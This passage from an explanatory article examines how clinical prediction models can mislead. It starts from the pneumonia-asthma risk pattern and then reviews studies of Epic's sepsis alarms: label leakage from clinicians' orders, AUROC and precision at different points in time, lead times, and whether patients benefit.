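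*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described a real pattern. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) attributes this explanation to doctors on the project, who thought it probable and added that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. Nobody seems to have tested how much each factor contributed, but the doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

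The prediction was accurate for past patients because they had received that care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made it accurate. Suppose the true risks were as follows (the figures are invented).

| Patient | Chance of dying in hospital care | Chance of dying at home | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 20% | 15 |
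| Without asthma | 8% | 10% | 2 |

If D_home and D_hospital are a patient's chances of dying under each kind of care, the decision depends on

benefit of admission = D_home − D_hospital

The project's records covered only patients admitted to hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) acknowledge in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model trained on these records predicts the risk of death in hospital. In the example, a perfect model would give the asthma patient a 5% risk and the other patient 8%, so a hospital relying on it would send home the asthma patient, who needs the bed more. More records of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

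Weighting the errors doesn't help either, although Ambrosino and colleagues did this carefully. When they weighted both kinds of error equally, their rules were 89.9% accurate but classified nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When they weighted a death among "low-risk" patients 30 times as heavily as a needless "high-risk" label, the rules classified 34.9% of patients as low risk, and about 1% of those had died. That was the death rate the project's clinicians wanted, though overall accuracy fell to 44.6%. But it was still a death rate under hospital care, and choosing a threshold after making a prediction works only if the prediction concerns the right event.

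Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on data that included outpatients. Such data can reveal D_home only for the kinds of patient whom doctors sometimes treat at home. If doctors admit everyone with asthma, the records contain no asthma patients treated at home. Randomly sending some asthma patients home would provide those records, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

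The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma pattern, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could read and edit. It shows the effect of each factor as a graph, and its AUROC was 0.857 on the larger of the project's datasets. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

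An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it makes the model treat asthma as neutral, which still underestimates these patients' risk if they are in more danger at home. To redraw it, the expert must decide how much danger asthma adds, and can't get that number from the hospital records. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training, presumably because a model could then learn the same pattern from related entries such as wheezing.

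Caruana also notes that the original prediction would suit an insurer estimating how many patients would survive, because those patients would still receive the usual care. The same model can be dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whom to admit.

### How an order reveals a suspicion

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill quickly, so hospitals use alarms that estimate each patient's risk several times an hour. The alarms are meant to get patients treated sooner.

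A doctor who suspects sepsis will often order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen), or antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's electronic record, which the alarm reads. An order for antibiotics is good evidence of sepsis, so a model can improve its predictions by using it. Unlike the dispute entry in the bank's closed fraud files, the order is available when the model makes its prediction. But an alarm triggered by the order gives the doctor no new information, because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

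The labels depend on the same orders. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, a patient has sepsis if signs of organ dysfunction appear around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers who apply this definition to electronic records count an infection as suspected if someone ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics at about the same time. A patient whose sepsis nobody notices is therefore labeled "no sepsis", and a model that predicted the labels perfectly would not raise an alarm for that patient, who needs it most.

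An alarm can therefore predict its label well without helping anyone. Hospitals need to answer three questions, each with a different kind of study.

| Question | Study that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the alarm predict sepsis? | Run it silently, so that clinicians don't see it, and compare its scores with later diagnoses |
| Does it come early enough? | Run it silently and count only alarms that precede the clinicians' own orders |
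| Do patients do better because of it? | Randomly assign patients or wards to have the alarm or not, and compare what happens to all of them |

### Outside tests of the first Epic model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model uses a form of logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on inputs that include antibiotics.

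*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, recall was 33% and precision was 12%. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients.

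Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Changing the threshold wouldn't change the AUROC, though. Epic and the researchers had also used different labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes. A code for the whole stay doesn't record when the sepsis began, so it can't show whether an alarm came before or after onset. A later evaluation by Cull and colleagues, which also relied on diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83.

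Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on timing. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier. The data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

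| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the share of all hospital stays with sepsis, so an alert at that stage did not help predict which patients would develop it.

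The model may have relied on clinicians' orders, but it also had less data early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 before the first relevant order and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the decline in Epic's model therefore probably comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and reliance on orders may account for the rest. Whatever the cause, this version gave clinicians at that hospital no useful early warning.

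### Version 2 against clinicians' own suspicion

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. They defined clinician recognition as the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The precision figure is for the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases before they met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the median lead time includes only the cases the alarm caught.

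| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These results considerably weaken the criticism. Excluding predictions made after clinicians' orders lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The new version also did better than the first at every site and threshold when both scored the same patients. But the first version's AUROC before the sepsis criteria were met was between 0.65 and 0.84 in this study, higher than in the 2021 test. This suggests that the patients in this study were easier to classify, so comparing 0.47 directly with 0.80 would exaggerate the improvement.

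The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count, because the second version isn't reliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A larger difficulty is that clinicians saw the alarms, so their responses could affect whether an alarm counted as correct. Suppose the alarm sounds for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection. If the doctor responds with a culture and two doses of antibiotics, the patient meets the definition of sepsis and the alarm counts as correct. But if an alarm leads a doctor to treat another patient's early infection before it damages any organs, that patient never meets the definition and the alarm counts as false.

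Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' responses to alarms may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alarms from the first version. This makes a large effect less likely. But a stable share could hide changes in which patients received the label, and the earlier alarms may have affected the records that the hospitals used to adjust the new model. Responses to alarms may also affect the lead times. If an alarm sounds at noon and a doctor orders a culture at two o'clock, the study records a lead of two hours, whether or not the alarm prompted the order.

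Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running version 2 silently. Their study covered 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. It compared three definitions of sepsis, including SEP-1, which is used for US hospital quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance.

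| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Effect of excluding predictions after cultures or antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | no decrease |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | small decrease |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | no decrease |

The Sepsis-3 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the orders for a culture or antibiotics. Predictions made before onset therefore already preceded those orders, and excluding predictions made after the orders could hardly have changed the result. Much the same may be true of the Adult Sepsis Event, whose onset also depends partly on orders. The small decrease for SEP-1 is more informative, and favours the model, because SEP-1 dates onset from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

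When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, however, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In Kamran and colleagues' study, lactate was the first relevant order in 47.1% of sepsis cases, so clinicians often act on a suspicion before they order a culture. But the same exclusion raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, from 0.24 to 0.38. This would be expected if the remaining patients were sicker on average. Sepsis would then be more common among them and harder to distinguish from other serious illness, so the fall in AUROC isn't clear evidence that the model relies on lactate orders.

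The mix of patients has a large effect on other results in the same study. About 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

At one threshold in the silent test, the alarm caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median lead of 3.4 hours. Clinicians couldn't see these alarms, so the alarms can't have caused the orders that followed. This is good evidence that version 2 often sounds before a culture or antibiotics. But 21.2% of all patients reached that threshold, and only 11.4% of those who did had sepsis.

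An alarm that sounds before the official onset of sepsis may still be too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alarm four hours before onset would be three hours late by that standard. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case than on a busy ward, so seven hours could be an overestimate.

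Developers can train a model to give more notice by moving the label earlier. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a 2019 public competition in which sepsis patients' records counted as positive from six hours before onset. But if the onset time still depends on a clinician's orders, the cases that clinicians missed still aren't labeled positive.

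AUROC doesn't show which of two alarms gives earlier warning. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (Valik, Ward and colleagues, 2023) compared two models with AUROCs of 0.950 and 0.949. With thresholds set so that each caught about 85% of cases, one gave an average of 7.3 hours' notice and the other 6.5. But at stricter thresholds, where each caught 42% of cases, the model that gave more notice raised 4.1 false alarms for every true one, while the other raised 2.8.

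Most of these figures count each patient once, by the highest score, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without adjusting it to local patients. When they counted each patient once, the AUROC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

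Counting by patient misses some false alarms. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used only the eight hours before onset, so they didn't count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours, yet found an AUROC of 0.84. Their model was adjusted to local patients, but the two studies also calculated AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and averaged the results. Pooling all hours can raise the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs.

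Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, muting alarms for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms caused later correct alarms for the same patients to be muted.

A study can also look at cases that clinicians had not yet suspected. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024), Brann, Sterling and colleagues separated sepsis patients who had a blood culture or sepsis screening ordered within 30 minutes of triage from those who did not. An alarm that catches many of the patients without these early orders could add to the staff's own judgement.

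### Whether patients do better

Even an accurate, early alarm saves a life only if it changes the patient's treatment and that change prevents a death. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerts are for patients with sepsis, a precision of 20%. If clinicians are already treating 150 of those patients, the alarm can help the other 50. If earlier treatment saves 4% of those 50, the alarm saves two lives. The 800 false alerts take up clinicians' time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

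The last step in that calculation is uncertain. Dutta and colleagues cite an association between each hour of delay and a 4% increase in mortality, but that doesn't mean every patient with a possible infection benefits from faster treatment. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* examined 34,087 patients and found that, for many with suspected sepsis, antibiotics within the recommended times may not improve short-term survival. About 40% of the patients had only possible sepsis. Very few of them developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to them.

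There is little evidence on the Epic alarms themselves. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the first version did not lead to patients getting antibiotics sooner. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after their hospital introduced an alert based on that version, and found 44% lower odds of death among sepsis patients afterward. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases.

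Diagnosing more mild cases could by itself produce a fall of that size. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 sepsis patients before it introduces the alert and 20 die, so the odds of death are 20 to 80. Afterwards, it diagnoses 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and another 63 with mild sepsis who all survive. The odds of death are now 20 to 143, which is 44% lower, even though the alert hasn't prevented any deaths.

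A randomised trial can avoid this by comparing everyone assigned to the alarm with everyone assigned to ordinary care, whether or not they are diagnosed with sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a 2022 trial in which Tarabichi and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, aiming to give antibiotics sooner. Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 measured whether patients did better, and both call for research that does.
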